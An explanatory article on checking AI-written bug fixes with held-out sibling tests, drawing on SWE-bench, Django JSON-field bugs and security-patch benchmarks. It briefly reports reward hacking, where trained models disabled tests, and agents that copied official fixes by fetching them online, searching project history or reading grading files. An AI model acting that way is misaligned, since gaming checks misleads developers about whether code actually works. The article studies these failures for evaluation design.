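# Checking machine-written software fixes with held-out sibling tests

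## What it means for a fix to pass a test

A test runs a program on particular inputs, so a change can pass the test while leaving the program wrong on other inputs. A held-out sibling test can reveal this. An AI system is given a failing test and changes the program's source code until that test passes. Someone then runs the sibling test, which the system was never given and which checks the same requirement under a different condition. If the sibling test fails, the repair did not fix the whole fault.

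### Reports, fixes and tests

Most repairs begin with a bug report, a description in ordinary prose of something a program does wrong. On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, bug reports and requests for new features are both called "issues". Reports are often short. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) uses as its worked example a two-sentence report about Django, a Python framework for building websites. JSON, a text format for data, puts strings in double quotation marks, but Django's administration pages displayed read-only JSON values in Python's notation, so `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared as `{'foo': 'bar'}`.

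A fix, or patch, is a change to the source code meant to remove the reported fault. It lists the lines to delete and add in each changed file of the project's repository (the full collection of its code).

A test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the expected result. This comparison is called an assertion, and the test fails if it doesn't hold. For the Django report, one test calls the display function with `{"foo": "bar"}` and asserts that the function returns exactly that text, including the double quotation marks. The faulty code fails this test. Code that returns the right text passes, but this only shows that it works for `{"foo": "bar"}`.

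A test needs an oracle, which decides what the right output is for a given input. Often the oracle is a developer who types the expected value into the assertion. It can also be the output of a trusted version of the program, or a crude rule such as "the program must not crash". The program under repair is a poor oracle. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, point out that tests built from the faulty program's behaviour would record the fault as correct.

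### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's agent. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and some standing instructions. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies with a final message.

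To fix a bug, an agent usually reads the report, searches the code, edits some files, runs tests, and edits again if a test fails. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes that agent's work as three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action, and verifying results.

In the bare loop, the agent finishes when the model stops producing tool calls, whether or not the code is right. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of the same agent, says that without a check the agent can run, the only signal available is that the work "looks done". A test is a better signal because the agent can run it, read the failure and try again. But the test also gives the agent a target, so it matters a great deal which tests the agent could see.

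### Shown, held-out and sibling tests

A shown test is a test, or an input that crashes the program, that the author of the fix can see or run while working. A held-out test is withheld from the author and used only to judge the result. The two differ only in whether the author has access, so the same test code can be shown in one project and held out in another.

A sibling test checks the same requirement as the shown test, but with another input, another caller (a different part of the program that uses the same function), or another system state. In the Django case, the developers' own test was both held out and a sibling. The shown test, which a language-model system had generated from the report, tried only `{"foo": "bar"}`. The developers' test, which the repair system never received, tried a nested dictionary, a list, a bare string, and a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings.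 JSON does not allow that last value, so the developers wanted Django to display it in Python notation instead.

The first fix failed the shown test, so the system revised the code with that test in view. The revised code converts the value to JSON and, if conversion fails, returns the placeholder the page uses for an empty field. It passes when the value is `{"foo": "bar"}`, but for the dictionary with the odd key it displays the placeholder, and an administrator would conclude that the field was empty.

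A fix is plausible if it passes every shown test, whether or not it is correct. A correct fix gives the intended behaviour in all the conditions that the requirement covers and breaks nothing else. If the shown tests are sound, every correct fix is also plausible, but those tests alone cannot distinguish a correct fix from one that is merely plausible.

"Sibling test" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Published studies mostly use "held-out test" or "hidden test", which indicate that the test is withheld but not what it checks. Ahmed and colleagues use both terms, and they use "test overfitting" for code that passes the observed tests but fails the hidden ones.

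The problem is older than language models. Researchers in automated program repair, in which software generates candidate patches and keeps those that pass the project's tests, call it "overfitting", a term Ye and colleagues trace to a 2015 study by Smith and colleagues. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) still sort patches into plausible, correct and overfitting.

Deciding whether a fix is correct is harder than these definitions suggest. Zhang and colleagues require that a correct patch be equivalent in meaning to the fix the developers intended. Researchers usually compare the machine's fix with the reference fix, the one that the project's developers accepted. The two can look nothing alike. Ye and colleagues describe a case from a Java charting library in which the developers reset two stored values inside a copying routine, while three repair tools all produced a patch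 that recalculates the bounds in a different routine. The analysts for one tool had labelled this patch correct, those for another had called it overfitting, and those for the third had recorded "unknown". A panel of outside experts had also judged it overfitting. After Ye and colleagues emailed the people behind the second and third tools, those people agreed that the patch was correct. People reading code can misjudge a fix, which is a large part of the appeal of running tests. The reference fix can be flawed too. Ye and colleagues found a few cases in which a machine's patch differed from the developers' version only because the developers' version was imperfect or included an optimisation.

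### How a benchmark grades a fix

SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks taken from real projects, is the best-known benchmark for judging machine-written fixes by held-out tests. How it was built explains what a published success rate measures.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 93,000 pull requests (proposed changes that developers discuss and then merge or reject) in 12 Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files, assuming that a developer who fixes a bug and edits the tests has probably written a test for that bug. From each change, they used the edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path as the task's tests, and the remaining edits as the reference fix.

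Next, Jimenez and colleagues ran those tests twice, once on the original code and once with the reference fix in place. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes with the reference fix. A pass-to-pass test passes before the fix and must still pass after it, which helps catch regressions, meaning correct behaviour that the fix breaks. They discarded tasks without a fail-to-pass test, as well as tasks whose tests called functions that the reference fix had created, since nobody could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

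To attempt a task, an agent receives the text of the report and the repository as it stood before the developers' change. "The tests are not shown to the agent," as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) puts it. Once the agent has finished, the grading program does the following:

1. It restores a clean copy of the old code and installs it.
2. It adds the developers' tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch.
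4. It runs the test files and compares each result with the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that this records a partial bug fix, a fix that causes a regression and an attempt that yields no valid patch as the same failure. This loses detail that is useful for studying how fixes go wrong. Jimenez and colleagues recover some of it in an appendix, where they separately count patches that pass some but not all of the fail-to-pass tests while breaking nothing, and patches that pass all of them but break something else.

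The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. So in a typical task the fault is judged fixed on the basis of one test, though one test can contain several assertions, as the developers' test for the Django report does. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the developers edited, so they are a sample of the project's tests. Only the fail-to-pass list is really held out, because many of the pass-to-pass tests were in the repository before the fix, where an agent can find and run them. However, Ahmed and colleagues note that the agent can't tell which of the existing tests should pass once the issue is resolved.

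A held-out test doesn't necessarily check a new condition, either. One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The bug report includes a line of code that crashes when it passes the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS`. The fail-to-pass test adds one assertion, that `kernS` returns the right expression for that same text. Agents don't see the test, but they do see its input in the bug report. One of the developers who screened tasks for OpenAI gave the test the best possible rating. That seems fair for the question they had to answer, which was whether a test would reject valid fixes. But the test would not expose a fix that works for this expression and fails for similar ones. Withholding a test keeps the agent from aiming at it directly, but the test is a sibling only if it also changes the condition being checked.

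Withholding tests can also fail before the task begins. The reports, fixes and tests in SWE-bench are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around the version used in the task. The model therefore had a good idea of what would pass the tests, even though they stayed hidden for the whole session. For this reason, and because it found many tests that reject correct fixes, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened.

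The grading scheme has remained in use since that decision. Multi-SWE-bench Java, a Java counterpart, uses the same measure of success, according to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026). SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, does too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes SWE-bench Pro tasks as requiring a solution that passes new tests without breaking existing functionality.

### One test as both instruction and check

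The first entry in Anthropic's *Claude Code common developer use cases* is "Fix a failing test". In this kind of everyday work, the developer gives the agent a failing test as the assignment, the agent edits until the test passes, and the developer takes the pass as the evidence that the job is done.

Most open issues arrive without a failing test, as Ahmed and colleagues observe, so someone has to write one. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends having the agent do it. The agent first reproduces the bug as a test, and the developer confirms that the test fails for the expected reason and saves it. The agent then attempts the fix, with edits to test files blocked. The guide calls a test that predates the fix and that the agent could not rewrite "proof the bug is gone".

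The precautions are good because they stop the agent from weakening the test and rule out a test that would have passed without the fix. But "proof" overstates the result, because the procedure proves only that the bug is gone in the one condition the test's writer had in mind. The agent could also read the test throughout. If the agent wrote the test, the same misreading of the bug report can end up in both the test and the fix, and the fix will then pass despite the mistake.

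A pass also means something different on a benchmark than in everyday use. On a benchmark, the agent decides when to stop and the held-out tests run afterwards, so a wrong fix has a real chance of failing. In everyday use, the agent commonly has to keep working until the test passes. A guide from Anthropic describes a setting that runs the developer's check as a script and won't let the agent's turn end until the check passes or has blocked the agent eight times in a row. Under a rule like that, nearly every fix that reaches the developer, right or wrong, has passed the test the agent was shown. The guide also suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result. That adds independence, but the model's opinion is not a test of the code under conditions the agent hadn't seen.

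## Why one passing test leaves the goal open

A program accepts many inputs, and a bug usually causes wrong results for only some of them, but a single test tries just one. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives a short formal account based on this fact. The paper predates the use of language models to fix bugs, but its account applies to any patch, whether a person or a program wrote it.

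### Faulty inputs and correct inputs

Yu and colleagues divide a program's possible inputs into a faulty set, which the program handles incorrectly, and a correct set, which it already handles correctly. In an object-oriented program (one built from objects that hold data and offer operations on it), an input is one or more objects together with the sequence of operations called on them. The same number can therefore belong to two different inputs if the program performed different operations beforehand. Yu and colleagues also assume that the program is almost correct, so the bug affects only some inputs.

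A fix changes what the program does on some inputs. Each input whose result changes falls into one of these groups:

- repaired inputs, which were faulty and now give the right result
- inputs that were faulty and now give a different wrong result
- broken inputs, which were correct and now give a wrong result

A perfect fix repairs the whole faulty set and breaks nothing in the correct set. Incomplete fixing means repairing only part of the faulty set, and regression means breaking at least one input in the correct set. A fix can have both defects. Yu and colleagues note that these defects match the problems that Gu and colleagues described in 2010 for patches written by people.

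On this account, passing the shown test establishes only that the fix repaired the input in that test. In the worst case, there is one failing test and the fix repairs only its input, so the program still fails on every other input in the faulty set.

### Three fixes for one small function

Yu and colleagues illustrate their method for adding machine-generated tests to a repair, UnsatGuided, with a toy function that also works well for explaining sibling tests:

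```
int f(int x) {
  if (x > 0 && x < 5)    // should be x < 8
    x++;
  else
    x--;
  return x;
}
```

The function should add 1 to any whole number above 0 and below 8, and subtract 1 from every other number. The code has 5 where it should have 8, so for the inputs 5, 6 and 7 it returns 4, 5 and 6 instead of 6, 7 and 8.

Suppose the shown test is f(7) = 8. A fix can pass it by making an exception for 7, with the condition `x == 7 || (x > 0 && x < 5)`, where `||` means "or". Raising the bound from 5 to 10 also passes the test, but the right fix raises it to 8.

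| Version of the code | f(5) | f(6) | f(7), shown | f(8) | f(9) | Sibling that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | |
| Faulty code | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | f(5) = 6 |
| Special case for 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | f(5) = 6 |
| Bound of 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | f(8) = 7 |
| Bound of 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | none |

The special case is an incomplete fix because it repairs 7 but leaves 5 and 6 wrong. The bound of 10 repairs every faulty input but causes a regression by breaking 8 and 9. The special case fails the sibling test f(5) = 6 and passes f(8) = 7, while the bound of 10 passes the first and fails the second. Checking a fix therefore requires siblings both among the inputs whose results should change and among those whose results should stay the same.

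The old code fails the sibling test f(5) = 6, as expected of a test for this bug, but it passes f(8) = 7 because it already handled 8 correctly. Someone who keeps only the tests that fail before the fix will discard f(8) = 7, the one test that exposes the bound of 10.

How close a sibling lies to the boundary also matters. Yu and colleagues start their own version of the example with four tests: f(0) = -1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8 and f(10) = 9. The last test is past the boundary, but the bound of 10 still passes it because 10 is not below 10. If the fix changes only the upper bound, bounds of 8, 9 and 10 all pass the four tests, and adding f(8) = 7 rules out 9 and 10.

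The repair tool in the example could not produce the special case for 7. It builds a condition from the variable x, "less than", "greater than", "and", and whole numbers. Any such condition picks out an unbroken run of numbers, so if it covers 1 and 7, it must also cover 5, and the test f(5) = 6 would add no constraint. A coding agent can write any code, including special cases, so the same test is useful for checking its fix.

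Even passing both sibling tests doesn't prove that a fix is correct. A fix with exceptions for 5 and 7 passes f(5) = 6, f(7) = 8 and f(8) = 7, but returns the wrong value for f(6). No finite list of tests can exclude every wrong function on the whole numbers. But an agent is unlikely to write an exception for 5 unless it has seen a test for 5, which is the practical reason for holding the sibling test out.

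Wrong fixes that pass the tests can easily outnumber right ones in real programs too. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that the mechanical edits available to an older repair system typically included no more than one correct patch per defect, while incorrect patches that passed the tests were much more common. Those proportions don't carry over directly to language models, which tend to produce code resembling what people write. But with either kind of system, the tests alone can't pick out the right patch, so a model also needs something else, such as a good interpretation of the report or a further test.

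### The Django case, value by value

The Django repair from the previous section (django-12308 in SWE-bench) went wrong less obviously than the toy function. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a system revised its fix until it passed a generated test that checked one dictionary (a collection of keys, each with a value). The fix then failed the developers' broader test.

Ahmed and colleagues print only two sentences of the bug report *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly* (Gagaro, 2020). In the full report, Gagaro also proposed that Django's `display_for_field` function, which turns a stored value into text for the page, call the JSON field's `prepare_value` method. Gagaro advised against calling `json.dumps`, Python's standard function for writing JSON, directly because that would mishandle invalid JSON input.

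The system's first fix called `prepare_value` and failed the generated test. Django has two types named `JSONField`, one for a database column and one for an input in an editing form. `prepare_value` belongs to the form version, but `display_for_field` receives the database version. *REDO* (2024), which describes a way to predict crashes in agents' patches without running them, includes a warning that a patch for this same task assumes a `prepare_value` method exists. A missing method probably caused the first fix here to fail too.

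The revised fix called `json.dumps` directly, against Gagaro's advice. SWE-bench supplies the text of the report, so the system very likely had that advice in its instructions.

Before any fix, `display_for_field` had no rule for JSON fields, so the page displayed their values, including the four in the developers' test, using a general display routine. This routine joins the items of a list with commas and otherwise uses Python's notation. Dudnik's later bug report, *Incorrect represent empty list from JSONField in ChangeList*, quotes a newer version of `display_for_field`, whose last line passes any value without a rule of its own to this routine.

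| Value in the field | Before any fix | After the revised fix | What the developers' test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` |
| `['a', 'b']` | `a, b` | `["a", "b"]` | `["a", "b"]` |
| `'a'` | `a` | `"a"` | `"a"` |
| `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | the placeholder for an empty field | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` |

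The revised fix gets the nested dictionary, the list and the string right, although the generated test contained none of them. It fails only on the dictionary whose key is a pair of strings. According to its documentation, Python's *json* module by default raises a `TypeError` for any key that isn't text, a number, true or false, or the empty value `None`. The revised fix catches this error and returns the placeholder, which is why it fails the held-out test. The developers' code, in the version that Dudnik quotes, catches the same error but passes the value to the general display routine.

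This is a regression in Yu and colleagues' terms. Before the fix, the page displayed the odd dictionary exactly as the developers' test requires, so the value belonged to the correct set and the fix broke it. The benchmark's labels don't show this because the developers' test also checks three other values that the old code gets wrong, so the whole test counts as fail-to-pass. A separate test of the odd dictionary would have passed on the old code.

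An administrator would rarely meet this exact value, because Django could not normally save it as JSON, so it is better read as a stand-in for any value that `json.dumps` can't write. A more realistic example is a JSON field for which the project supplies its own encoder, which tells `json.dumps` how to write other types such as dates. The developers' code passes that encoder along, but the revised fix does not. If the field turned its stored text back into dates on loading, the revised fix would display the placeholder for those dates too. None of the developers' four values would catch this mistake on its own.

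### Four ways a test leaves the goal open

People filed several more bug reports about Django's JSON fields over the following years. Together with django-12308, these reports are real examples of four ways a fix can pass a test without meeting the goal.

The simplest gap is an input that nobody tried. The developers' test for django-12308 is much broader than the generated one, but its text is all unaccented English letters. ZhaoQi99 later reported, in *Admin doesn't display properly unicode chars in JSONFields*, that Chinese text came out as codes, so that 中国 ("China") appeared as `\u4e2d\u56fd`. The accepted fix had routed read-only values through `json.dumps`, which writes such codes by default. In a read-only field containing 中国, the fix corrected the quotation marks but made the previously readable characters unreadable. This input therefore belongs to the group that was faulty before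 the fix and is wrong in a different way after it. Django (2020) listed the correction in the notes for version 3.1.3 that November, about six months after the original fix. The developers' fix and test had both missed the same condition, so grading by that test could not have revealed the fault.

**Unexercised callers or states.** A test can use the right input but send it through only one part of the program, or try it in only one configuration. The Chinese-text bug became another SWE-bench task, django-13512, and *SWE-Doctor* (2026) shows how a generated test led an agent to an incomplete fix. The test put `{"country": "中国"}` into an editable form and checked the resulting text. The agent then corrected the conversion only for forms, whereas the developers had also corrected `display_for_field`, which does the conversion for read-only pages. To expose the remaining fault, a sibling test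 has to send the same Chinese text to the read-only page, because trying Greek or Arabic text in the form would not reveal it.

People make this mistake too. Simon Charette reviewed a contributor's patch for the bug Gagaro reported and objected that it recognised a JSON field by the name of its type. He wrote that this was brittle and "doesn't account for inheritance". A project can define its own JSON field that inherits Django's behaviour but has a different name. The patch would have skipped that field, but any test that used the standard field would have passed. A fault can also remain in similar code elsewhere after one copy is fixed. Christofides (2024), in *HStoreField shows nonASCII characters as unicode-escaped in the admin*, found the same escape codes in a related type of field more than three years after the JSON field was fixed.

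**Weak assertions.** A test can also reach the faulty condition but check too little of the result. The generated test in *SWE-Doctor* asserts that the form contains 中国 and does not contain the codes. If a fix replaced `json.dumps` with Python's own notation, both assertions would hold, but the form would contain single quotation marks, which are not valid JSON and are what Gagaro originally complained about. Comparing the whole text with the expected text would catch this without a new input.

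The weakest common assertion is that the program must not crash. A test could give the revised fix the odd dictionary from django-12308, check only for a crash, and succeed, because the placeholder is valid text. A patch that removes a feature can also pass a weak check. Yu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that the vast majority of patches from three early repair tools avoided the bug by deleting functionality. Yu and colleagues' input-set account does not cover weak assertions. They assume that a fix which passes the previously failing test has repaired that test's input, but this is true only if the assertion rejects every wrong result.

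Sometimes nobody has said what the right result is. Gagaro asks for valid JSON on the page but doesn't say what should appear for a value that has no JSON form. The developers chose Python's notation. One could object that their test requires something Gagaro never mentioned, and the objection would have some merit if a fix displayed, say, an error message. It has much less merit for the revised fix, which replaced a readable value with a sign that the field was empty. Bug reports rarely include a requirement to leave working behaviour alone, but most developers would take it for granted.

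Other cases are harder to judge. Dudnik complained that an empty list in a JSON field appeared as blank text when he expected `[]`, although an empty dictionary appeared as `{}`. Sarah Boyce, who handled the report, closed it without a change because she thought the behaviour looked intentional and wanted more opinions before altering it. The machine's revised fix from django-12308, which was rejected, converts every value it can, so it would have displayed `[]` as Dudnik wanted.

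This complicates any check that treats the reference fix as the standard. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looks for wrong patches by generating tests on which a patch and the reference fix behave differently. An incorrect patch must differ somewhere from a correct reference, but a patch that copied Django's original fix would have had the same trouble with Chinese text and shown no difference. A difference also doesn't prove the patch wrong, as the empty list shows, so someone still has to decide which behaviour the project wants.

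Developers can change their minds about this within a single discussion. Mariusz Felisiak first closed ZhaoQi99's report without a fix and reclassified it as a feature request, because he believed the change would cause storage problems in MySQL, a database system. ZhaoQi99 replied that the function only affected what the admin pages displayed. Felisiak agreed, allowed a patch after all and marked the bug as a release blocker, meaning it was serious enough to hold up a release. Someone writing a test on the day of the first decision would have had no good reason to make it reject the codes.

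### Misreadings and deliberate special cases

A failed sibling test shows that a fix is wrong, but not why the agent wrote it. In the toy function, an agent might write the special case for 7 because it misread the report as a complaint about 7 alone, or because an exception for 7 is the quickest way to make the test pass. In both cases f(5) returns 4, and the test output is identical.

Ahmed and colleagues relate test overfitting to reward hacking, in which a model trained by rewards finds a loophole that raises the reward but defeats its purpose. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of training could lead a model to disable tests instead of improving the code. But Ahmed and colleagues don't sort their own overfitted patches by cause, so these patches can't be assumed to be cheating. They don't even separate weak patches from weak generated tests, because that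 would take close reading that is hard to do at scale.

The django-12308 patch looks like an honest error. It converts JSON values in general rather than targeting `{"foo": "bar"}`, and programmers commonly return a default when a conversion fails. Code that compares its input with the exact value in the shown test would be much more suspicious, though still not conclusive, since real requirements sometimes contain exceptions. To learn more, a reviewer has to read the patch and the record of the agent's session. Whether the error was honest does not affect whether this fix is acceptable, but it should affect how closely the reviewer checks the same agent's other fixes.

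## How often fixes pass the shown check and fail held-out tests

To measure test overfitting, researchers collect the fixes that pass a first check, run held-out tests on them, and count the failures. If 100 fixes pass the first check and 30 of those fail a held-out test, the overfitting rate is 30%. Fixes that fail the first check are excluded because nobody would accept them as finished. In the cleanest measurements, the first check comes from someone other than the agent, such as an instructor, the person who reported the bug, or the project's developers. Those measurements range from about 10% to about 70%, and each figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed.

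### Student programs and early repair tools

In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues published *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, which reported what they believed was the first systematic measurement. They collected 998 faulty programs that students in an introductory C course had submitted as homework. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

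Each assignment had two independent test suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the text of the assignment, dividing the possible inputs into groups and picking an input from each. Smith and colleagues produced the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to find inputs that reach its different branches. They ran KLEE on a correct solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch.

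They then gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, two repair tools that don't use language models. Both make candidate patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg combines and mutates its more promising patches over many rounds, while TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits. Whenever a tool produced a patch that passed all the tests it was shown, Smith and colleagues ran the KLEE tests on the patched program.

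The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 69% for GenProg and 72% for TrpAutoRepair. A median of 75% means that at least half of each tool's patches failed at least one held-out test, though these figures don't give the exact share. When the original program already passed most of its tests, the tools broke held-out tests at least as often as they repaired them, since a careless patch to such a program can break many more tests than it can fix.

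Smith and colleagues also gave the tools only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's suite, and the patches passed fewer held-out tests on average. When they swapped the suites, giving the tools the KLEE tests and checking the patches with the instructor's tests, the patches generalised much worse, even though the KLEE tests covered every branch of a correct solution. Tests written by a person from the requirement guided the tools better than tests generated from code.

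The students also overfitted to the instructor's tests, even though they had not read them. Each student's final submission counted as a human fix for that student's earlier faulty versions, and the tools did no worse than the students on held-out tests. After each submission, the grading system told students only how many tests they had passed. Their grade depended on that number, so a full score gave them a reason to stop even if the program was still wrong.

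None of these percentages applies to a modern agent working on a large project. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, and the tools could only rearrange existing code. But later studies kept the design of using one set of tests to guide the fix and an independent set to evaluate it.

### Security bugs and the crashing input

Security bug reports often include a proof of concept, which is an input or a short program that triggers the fault, usually by crashing the software. Testing a fix against it takes little effort, and some benchmarks for security fixes use no other check.

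*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured how much that check misses, using 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug had a proof of concept and the tests that the project's maintainers added with their own fix. After an agent finished, a grading program built the project and ran the proof of concept ten times, because some faults are intermittent. It then ran the project's older tests, added the maintainers' new tests, and ran the whole suite again.

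They put three Claude models through the same agent program, OpenCode, with these results:

| Model | Fixes that stopped the crash, out of 112 | Of those, fixes that failed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (78%) | 38 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (85%) | 41 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90%) | 33 (33%) |

The projects' older tests did little to help spot the bad fixes, because 95% to 97% of each model's fixes passed them.

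The drop from 44% to 33% may be progress, but the 33% for Opus is based on only 101 fixes, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 24% to 42%. Le and colleagues ran each model once and put little weight on small differences.

The clearest example comes from PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, and it crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty list. The faulty code added the internal numbers for the endpoints' types and used the total to decide whether both were text. A mixed pair could reach the same total as two pieces of text, so the function read something that wasn't text as if it were, and crashed.

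Le and colleagues compare two patches for this bug. The maintainers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the arithmetic and raises an error just before the dangerous read if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. However, PHP is designed to accept a number together with text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the `'0'` and return a list of numbers. The maintainers' test makes that call and compares the result with the exact list. The defensive patch fails because it raises an error. The maintainers' test is a full sibling test because it calls the same function with a different second endpoint. It also checks that the result is correct, while the proof of concept only checked that PHP didn't crash.

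Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the PHP patch, which removes a real crash and fails with a visible error. It better describes a patch that hides the fault and lets the program continue with wrong data.

### What changes when the agent sees the check

In the comparison of the three models, the agents were given a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project. For C and C++, the description included a crash trace. The agents did not have the proof of concept, so strictly speaking it was a second held-out check, though a weak one.

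In a separate experiment closer to everyday work, Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs twice, once without the proof of concept and once with it. In Go, the proof of concept is a short readable program that calls the faulty function. Seeing it helped the agent stop the fault in 59 cases instead of 43, but the number of fixes that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Among fixes that passed this first check by stopping the fault, the share that failed the maintainers' tests rose from about 40% to about 50%.

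The same change made no difference to either count on the 25 C and C++ bugs. For these bugs, the proof of concept is usually a file of raw bytes, which tells a reader little, and the crash trace in the description already showed where the program failed.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 213 C and C++ tasks. It always gives the agent the crashing input, then tests the fix on related inputs. The researchers found these by fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. One round started from the original crashing input and stayed close to its path through the code, yielding a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug. A more general round yielded a median of four. The benchmark also uses inputs that caused no crash, on which a fixed program should give the same output as a version the researchers repaired by hand. Each fix must also pass the project's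 unit tests.

The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. Of the fixes that did so, 16% to 23% still crashed on a related input, depending on the agent. 39% to 42% failed at least one of the checks.

An example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language, shows what the related inputs catch. Before mruby runs a program, its compiler translates the code into simpler instructions. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array. In one situation it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then tried to read the 15 arguments from an array, and read memory it should not have.

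The reported crash occurred when a program assigned to part of a string. The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler, whereas an agent added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but assigning to part of an array in the same way still crashed, because a different routine reads the arguments there. Also, if the first argument to the string operation happened to be an array, the new check let it through and the program silently used the wrong data. Exposing these faults takes one test with another caller and one with another input, because the original crashing input triggers neither.

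Shen and colleagues chose PatchBench's tasks to penalize agents that just add a guard at the crash site. They kept only bugs whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash trace, so such a guard is nearly always wrong. PatchBench is therefore a good test of whether an agent looks for the cause, but its failure rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of security bugs.

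*P2Patch* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an "exploiter" attacks each patch after it has passed its first validation. It reports that, across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the exploiter got past these patches in 41% of runs. One would expect an attacker to find more failures than a fixed set of tests, because an attacker can adapt to each patch.

### Leaked answers and spoiled verdicts

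Held-out tests say nothing useful about a fix that the agent copied from the developers. Le and colleagues traced three ways this happened, all with Anthropic's Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- With web access left on, an agent working on a Go package called xz spent its first four tool calls fetching web pages. The last of these was the developers' own fix.
- An agent working on bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages, had the project's full history of changes. The bug report mentioned an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the history for that number, found a change containing the same edit as the official fix, and followed it almost line for line.
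- In an early version of the researchers' own setup, an agent had permission to read the files meant for the grading program. It opened a configuration file that gave the location of the official patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly.

A careful developer given a hint like the one in the bluemonday report would search the project's history, and in ordinary work that is good practice. But an agent that does this during a measurement can find the existing fix and copy it. Copied fixes tend to pass every test, so leaks of this kind lower the measured overfitting rate. In their standard setup, Le and colleagues delete the project's history, turn off the web tools and keep the grading files out of the agent's reach.

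A test setup can't remove what a model learned in training. On SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 public security bugs, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' patches, compared with 11% when the underlying models worked without an agent's tools. They attribute this to memorisation and suggest that the extra context helps a model recall a patch. Another explanation is that agents find the right fix more often, and right fixes for the same bug tend to look alike. Under either explanation, they made a sensible change for PatchBench by moving each old bug into a newer version of its project and rewriting the code around it, so that the historical patch no longer applied.

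Grading can also fail a correct fix. For a bug in Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent wrote a correct fix and then updated an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same lines of the same test file, so the grading program could not insert their version and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found collisions like this in up to about 32% of cases in a full run. These collisions would make good fixes look overfitted, so the researchers now restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the maintainers' tests.

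### Defects that the developers missed too

Developers can miss the same condition in both a fix and its tests, as they did with Chinese text in Django's JSON fields. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to find out whether agents do better. They used cases where a project's developers had missed something and repaired it later.

Each of its 212 tasks consists of two real changes to the same project. The first achieved its purpose but introduced a defect, and the second repaired that defect a median of 88 days later. The agent receives the code from before the first change and a description of what that change should achieve. It sees no tests from either change and no mention of the defect. Patel and colleagues then run the first change's tests to check whether the agent made the intended change, and the second change's tests to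 check whether it avoided the defect.

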